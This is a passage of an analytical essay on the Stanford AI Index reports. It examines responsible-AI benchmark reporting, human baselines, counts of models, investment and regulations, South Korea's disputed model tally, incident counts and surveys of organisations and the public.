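The first two rows aren't directly comparable because almost all the responsible AI tests changed. Only BBQ remained from the 2024 list of five. TruthfulQA, the most widely reported of the five, was gone by 2025, when Reuel wrote that it had "struggled to gain traction". The new list has nine tests and puts more emphasis on security. It includes HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

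The 2026 table used the same nine tests, but the number of ticks fell from 17 to 5. OpenAI accounted for 11 of the 12 lost ticks. Its two models in the 2025 table, o1 and GPT-4.5, had six each, while its only model in the 2026 table, GPT-5.2, had one. Other developers went from 5 ticks in 45 cells to 4 in 54. OpenAI had created at least three of the nine tests, so the list suited it in the first year. A developer that later moved to newer tests would lose ticks without necessarily testing less.

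The rules for awarding ticks were slightly more lenient for general ability tests. A developer got the MMLU tick for reporting MMLU or either of two later variants, but each responsible AI test had to appear under its own name. Even so, developers reported general tests less consistently in 2026 than the chapter's "almost all" suggests. The list of general tests had grown to include hard new ones such as FrontierMath, and xAI's Grok 4.1 had no ticks in either table.

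The Stanford AI Index concluded that the gap "persists", and its figures support that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the most responsible AI ticks of any model, three out of nine. The comparison includes no models released after late 2025, so it doesn't show whether developers agreed on a common set in the safety documents they published with their models during 2026.

A single set of tests may also not suit every part of responsible AI. The Stanford AI Index points out that a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis. Refusal of dangerous requests is easier to test the same way everywhere, and most of the progress has been in that area.

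That progress came mainly from outside the companies. HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers introduced in late 2024, runs many developers' models through the same five tests, including BBQ and HarmBench, and averages the results. This provides some of the scores that developers leave out. For example, HELM Safety covers Gemini 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which have no responsible AI ticks in the 2026 table.

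AIR-Bench, another 2024 suite, takes its 314 detailed risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It measures how often a model refuses risky requests. In the 2025 edition, refusal rates ranged from 25% for DBRX Instruct to 91% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These two suites can also rank models differently, as DecodingTrust and Do-Not-Answer did, and here differences in version don't explain it. The same release of OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.95 on HELM Safety, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku's 0.88, but refused only 45% of the requests in AIR-Bench, against 83% for Claude 3 Haiku. One likely reason is that HELM Safety also lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests.

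AILuminate, a newer benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent". Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. Scores on HELM Safety are nearing the maximum, with most models from 2024 and 2025 between 0.90 and 0.98. These scores are too close together to show much about which models are safer.

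## The report's other findings: test scores, counts and surveys

By 2023 the best models were close to the maximum score on many tests of general ability, and researchers were writing harder ones. The AI Index 2024 report compares models with people on old and new tests. The first of its ten takeaways is that AI "beats humans on some tasks, but not on all".

### Models against people

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), the report's second chapter, tracks nine benchmarks, each for a different kind of task, and gives the best model's score each year as a percentage of a human score. By this measure, AI passed people at image classification in 2015, basic reading comprehension in 2017, answering questions about pictures in 2020, and natural language inference (judging what a text implies) in 2021. It still trailed on competition mathematics and on visual commonsense reasoning, which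 requires a model to answer a question about a picture and pick the right reason for its answer. Some newer tests outside the nine showed wider gaps.

| Benchmark | Task | Best AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 84.3% | 90% |
| VCR | Visual commonsense reasoning | 81.6 | 85 |
| MMMU | Questions from six disciplines, many with images | 59.4% | 82.6% |
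| GPQA | Expert-written science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web | 41.0% | 72.5% |
| ConceptARC | Abstract analogy puzzles | 69% | 95% |

The human scores are called *human baselines*. A baseline is what particular people scored on a test, or what researchers think they would have scored, so it depends heavily on who the people are. On GPQA, the 72.5% is for experts in the subject of the question, while non-experts got only about 30%. (Stanford HAI's text gives 65% and 34% instead, apparently for a different selection of the questions.)

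The human baseline for MATH is very demanding. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley, who made the test, gave 20 of its problems to a handful of university students. One who disliked mathematics solved eight. The 90% baseline is the score of a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. So when Stanford HAI reported that AI "trails behind" humans on this test, it was comparing AI with one of the best young mathematicians in the world. A model that scored 84.3% was already far ahead of most people.

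Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% human baseline for MMLU from the results of top test-takers in real exams, such as the American medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they had no results. Gemini Ultra beat this estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. Google got that score by sampling 32 answers to each question and taking the most common one if enough of them agreed. With the more usual method, showing the model five worked examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, well below the baseline. The co-directors' statement that it was the first language model to reach "human-level performance" on MMLU is therefore true only with Google's sampling method and this rough estimate of human performance.

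The takeaway also lists planning among the tasks where AI trails people, but the chapter's section on planning gives no human score for comparison. It reports that GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about 34% of 600 block-stacking puzzles, a poor result for such a simple-looking task.

A high score on a narrow test can also be misleading. A system built on GPT-4 solved 96.3% of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, but the best model on SWE-bench solved only 4.8% of its 2,294 problems, which come from real software projects. Either coding test alone would give the wrong idea of what models could do in 2023.

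The list of tasks where AI trails also depends on which tests researchers are using. The Index team dropped at least 15 benchmarks from the previous edition, mostly because scores had stopped improving, and added 18 others. As long as researchers keep replacing easy tests with hard ones, AI will usually trail on some of them. The report's finding on competition mathematics, at least, is long out of date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

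### Counting models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2024) counts 89 notable models produced in 2023, as chosen by Epoch AI. Companies produced 51 of them, universities produced 15, companies and universities together produced 21, and governments produced two. Universities therefore helped produce 36 of the 89, or 40%.

The United States had 61 notable models, the European Union 21 and China 15. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper worked at an institution based there, so a paper with authors in Paris and New York counts once for France and once for the United States. The counts for the ten countries in Stanford HAI's chart therefore add up to 109, although there were only 89 models.

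The count of foundation models comes from Ecosystem Graphs, the Stanford catalogue, as it stood in early January 2024. It lists 149 releases in 2023, more than double the 72 in 2022. Of the 149, 98 were open, meaning anyone could download the model's parameters. Another 23 offered limited access, as GPT-4 did, and only their developers could use the other 28. Stanford HAI's highlights describe the 98 as "open-source", which uses the term loosely, since a company can release a model's parameters but keep its training data and code private.

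Open models' two-thirds share of releases also doesn't measure their capability, because a small experimental model counts as much as GPT-4. On ten benchmarks that the Index team selected, closed models had a median advantage of 24.2% over open ones.

The country totals in the two lists of models don't match well. France has eight notable models but only one foundation model, while the United Kingdom has four notable models and eight foundation models. Some of the difference arises because the lists cover different things. But the French company Mistral AI released several language models that year, so a total of one foundation model for France should have looked suspicious.

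### Counting money and rules

The investment figures come from Quid, which tracked private investment in AI startups that had raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Startups working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, raised $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Yet total private investment in AI fell for the second year in a row. Since investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion, investment in the rest of the field must have fallen by more than that.

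The count covers money going into startups and leaves out what Google or Microsoft spent on their own research and data centres, so the overall fall doesn't show that the industry was spending less on AI. The fall didn't last, either. Lee (2025), in *Korea shows sluggish progress in AI development*, reported that US private investment rose from $67.2 billion to $109.08 billion in the next edition.

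To count AI regulations, the Index team searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 25 AI-related regulations from federal agencies in 2023, compared with 16 in 2022 and one in 2016. The *sharp increase* of 56.3% reported in the takeaways is therefore an increase of nine regulations. The search can pick up rules in which AI is a minor matter, and it misses state laws. The count is decent evidence that agencies were paying more attention to AI, but a poor measure of how tightly they regulated it.

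### South Korea's missing models

The 2024 edition ranked South Korea first in the world for AI patents per person, but credited it with no foundation models in 2023 and no notable models. The Asia Business Daily (2024) noted that even Egypt had two notable models.

Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI centre at the internet company Naver, objected publicly on 17 April, two days after publication. Lee (2024), in *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director*, reports that Ha complained that the Index had changed its source since 2023 and now relied on Stanford's own catalogue, which left out many major models. Ha wrote that Naver's HyperCLOVA had nearly 100 citations, dozens of related papers and an interface for outside programmers. The Ministry of Science and ICT also rejected the finding and named three Korean models: Naver's HyperCLOVA X, LG's Exaone 2.0 and Samsung's Gauss.

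All three came out in 2023, and at least HyperCLOVA X, a large general-purpose language model, clearly fits the definition of a foundation model, so the zero was wrong. The error is stranger because the original HyperCLOVA, from 2021, appears in the same chapter, in a chart of training costs drawn from Epoch AI's database. One of the Index's suppliers knew about Naver's work, but nobody seems to have checked the other supplier's list against that database.

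The zero for *notable* models is less clearly an error, because Epoch AI's criteria leave room for judgment. A model can be large and useful without advancing the state of the art or attracting many citations.

Stanford HAI warned in a footnote to the chapter that the catalogue may "underreport models from certain nations like South Korea and China", but the headlines reported the figure of zero. Lee's article of 17 April quotes a version of this warning, so it was in the chapter within two days of publication. It may have been there from the start, though the team could have added it in response to the complaints.

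There is little evidence of how the editors replied. *South Korea Moves to Address Misrepresentation in AI Research*, a short notice that circulated on social media, reports that the chief editor was interested in working with the Korean authorities on future editions and that the ministry planned to meet the Stanford team. The editors do not appear to have published a corrected count for 2023. Two years later, Korean newspapers still gave the country's total in the 2024 edition as zero.

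Some Koreans thought the complaint was misdirected. In *Where is our AI command center?*, Kim, a computer scientist at the university KAIST, argued that the country should publicise its breakthroughs instead of correcting other people's reports, and should publish more in English. Kim was writing about national strategy, but differences in publicity and language could also explain how such a gap arises. Researchers in California who maintain a catalogue of models will more easily find one with an English paper and a public download than one that a Korean company launches at home.

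Korea's count of notable models rose to one in the 2025 edition, with LG's Exaone 3.5 (The Asia Business Daily, *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'*, 2025). The 2026 edition, published on 13 April, counted five. The ministry again asked Stanford to check, and announced on 23 April that the count would rise to eight. Four of the eight are from LG, and Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver have one each (DigitalToday, 2026).

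This dispute was milder, because five models already put Korea third in the world. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) gives the United States 50 and China 30, so the extra three did not change Korea's rank. But a count that grows by 60% after one request is not very reliable. Five of the eight models came from the Korean government's programme to develop foundation models, so the ministry had an obvious interest in the result.

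Fixing the count this way makes one country's total more accurate but may make comparisons between countries less accurate. Korea got a recount because it has a ministry that reads the Index closely and writes to Stanford. A country without such a ministry keeps whatever number it was given.

### Incidents and reports of incidents

Reuel counted 123 AI incidents in 2023 using the AI Incident Database, 32.3% more than in 2022. The next edition reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023. The database's total for 2023 must therefore have grown by about a fifth after Reuel's count. This is normal for a collection whose editors keep adding older cases, but comparing the two editions' counts directly makes the rise look like 89%.

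The 2026 edition gives a figure of 362 for 2025. That number will also rise if the database keeps growing as it did before.

Even if the total were settled, it would measure how many incidents were reported rather than how much harm occurred. Reuel attributes the increase both to wider use of AI and to greater awareness of misuse, and notes that earlier incidents may have gone unreported. The count doesn't separate these causes. It also isn't adjusted for how much people use AI. If people used AI ten times as much and reported twice as many incidents, each use would have become safer, judging by the reports.

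The cases differ enormously in severity as well. Reuel's examples include sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, which people viewed more than 45 million times in 17 hours, and a Tesla that detected a pedestrian at a crossing but didn't slow down. Each would add one to the total. (The Swift images date from January 2024, so they are not among the 123, though the chapter's highlights mention them right after that figure.)

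The database is still useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but readers can't treat its yearly total as a measure of danger without knowing how many cases went unreported and how much people used AI.

### What companies and the public reported

Stanford researchers and Accenture surveyed more than 1,000 organisations in 20 countries and 19 industries in February and March 2024. Respondents saw a list of 14 risks and selected all those relevant to how their organisation used AI.

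Reuel names privacy and data governance as the leading concern "across the globe", but it did not lead in every region. Among the risks Reuel reports, privacy came first in Europe (56%), Asia (55%) and Latin America (52%), but fourth in North America (42%), behind security (49%), reliability (47%) and transparency (43%). Fairness came last everywhere, with only 20% in North America. Some of the regional differences are not statistically significant. They are also hard to interpret, because a company might select few risks either out of complacency or because it makes little use of AI.

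Most organisations in every region reported that they had fully implemented at least one safeguard against the risks they had selected in the survey. Only 25% in Asia, 18% in Europe and 17% in North America had more than half of the safeguards on the researchers' list.

The survey relies on companies' descriptions of themselves, and nobody inspected their safeguards. Respondents who want their company to look responsible have a reason to interpret "fully" generously, so the low numbers are more informative than the high ones. Only about a fifth of large companies claimed to have more than half of the measures, and the true share is probably no higher. The survey also doesn't cover small companies, because every participant had at least $500 million in revenue.

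Opinion polls don't have quite the same difficulty, because people are the best available source on their own feelings. The polling company Ipsos found in 31 countries that 66% of people expected AI to change their lives dramatically within three to five years, up from 60% a year earlier, and that 52% felt nervous about AI products and services, up 13 percentage points. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up about 15 points from 2022.

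The two 52% figures measure different things, and their match is a coincidence. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with separate statements, so someone could be both nervous and excited, while Pew asked which feeling was stronger. Ipsos also polls online, so its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population.

Expecting AI to change daily life doesn't always mean fearing it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Technology That Will Change Daily Life* (2024), 82% of South Koreans expected AI to change daily life, the highest share among the 31 nations, compared with 57% of Americans. But 44% of South Koreans expressed fear of AI products, which is below the average for nervousness. The polls are good evidence that unease grew between 2022 and 2023, but they don't show whether AI had become more dangerous or which rules people would support.

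### Use by policymakers

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* states in its introduction that senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had cited earlier editions, but gives no examples. The clearest documented cases are Korean. For example, the Software Policy & Research Institute, which advises the Korean government, published a report on the 2025 edition and its implications, *AI Index 2025의 주요 내용 및 시사점*.

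South Korea's science ministry, which had disputed the 2024 edition, issued a statement on the 2026 one. According to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026), the ministry said the country ranked third in notable models and first in patents per person. The year before, Korea had placed fourth in notable models with only one, tied with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The ministry also cited Korea's second place among G20 countries for the number of AI laws passed since 2016.
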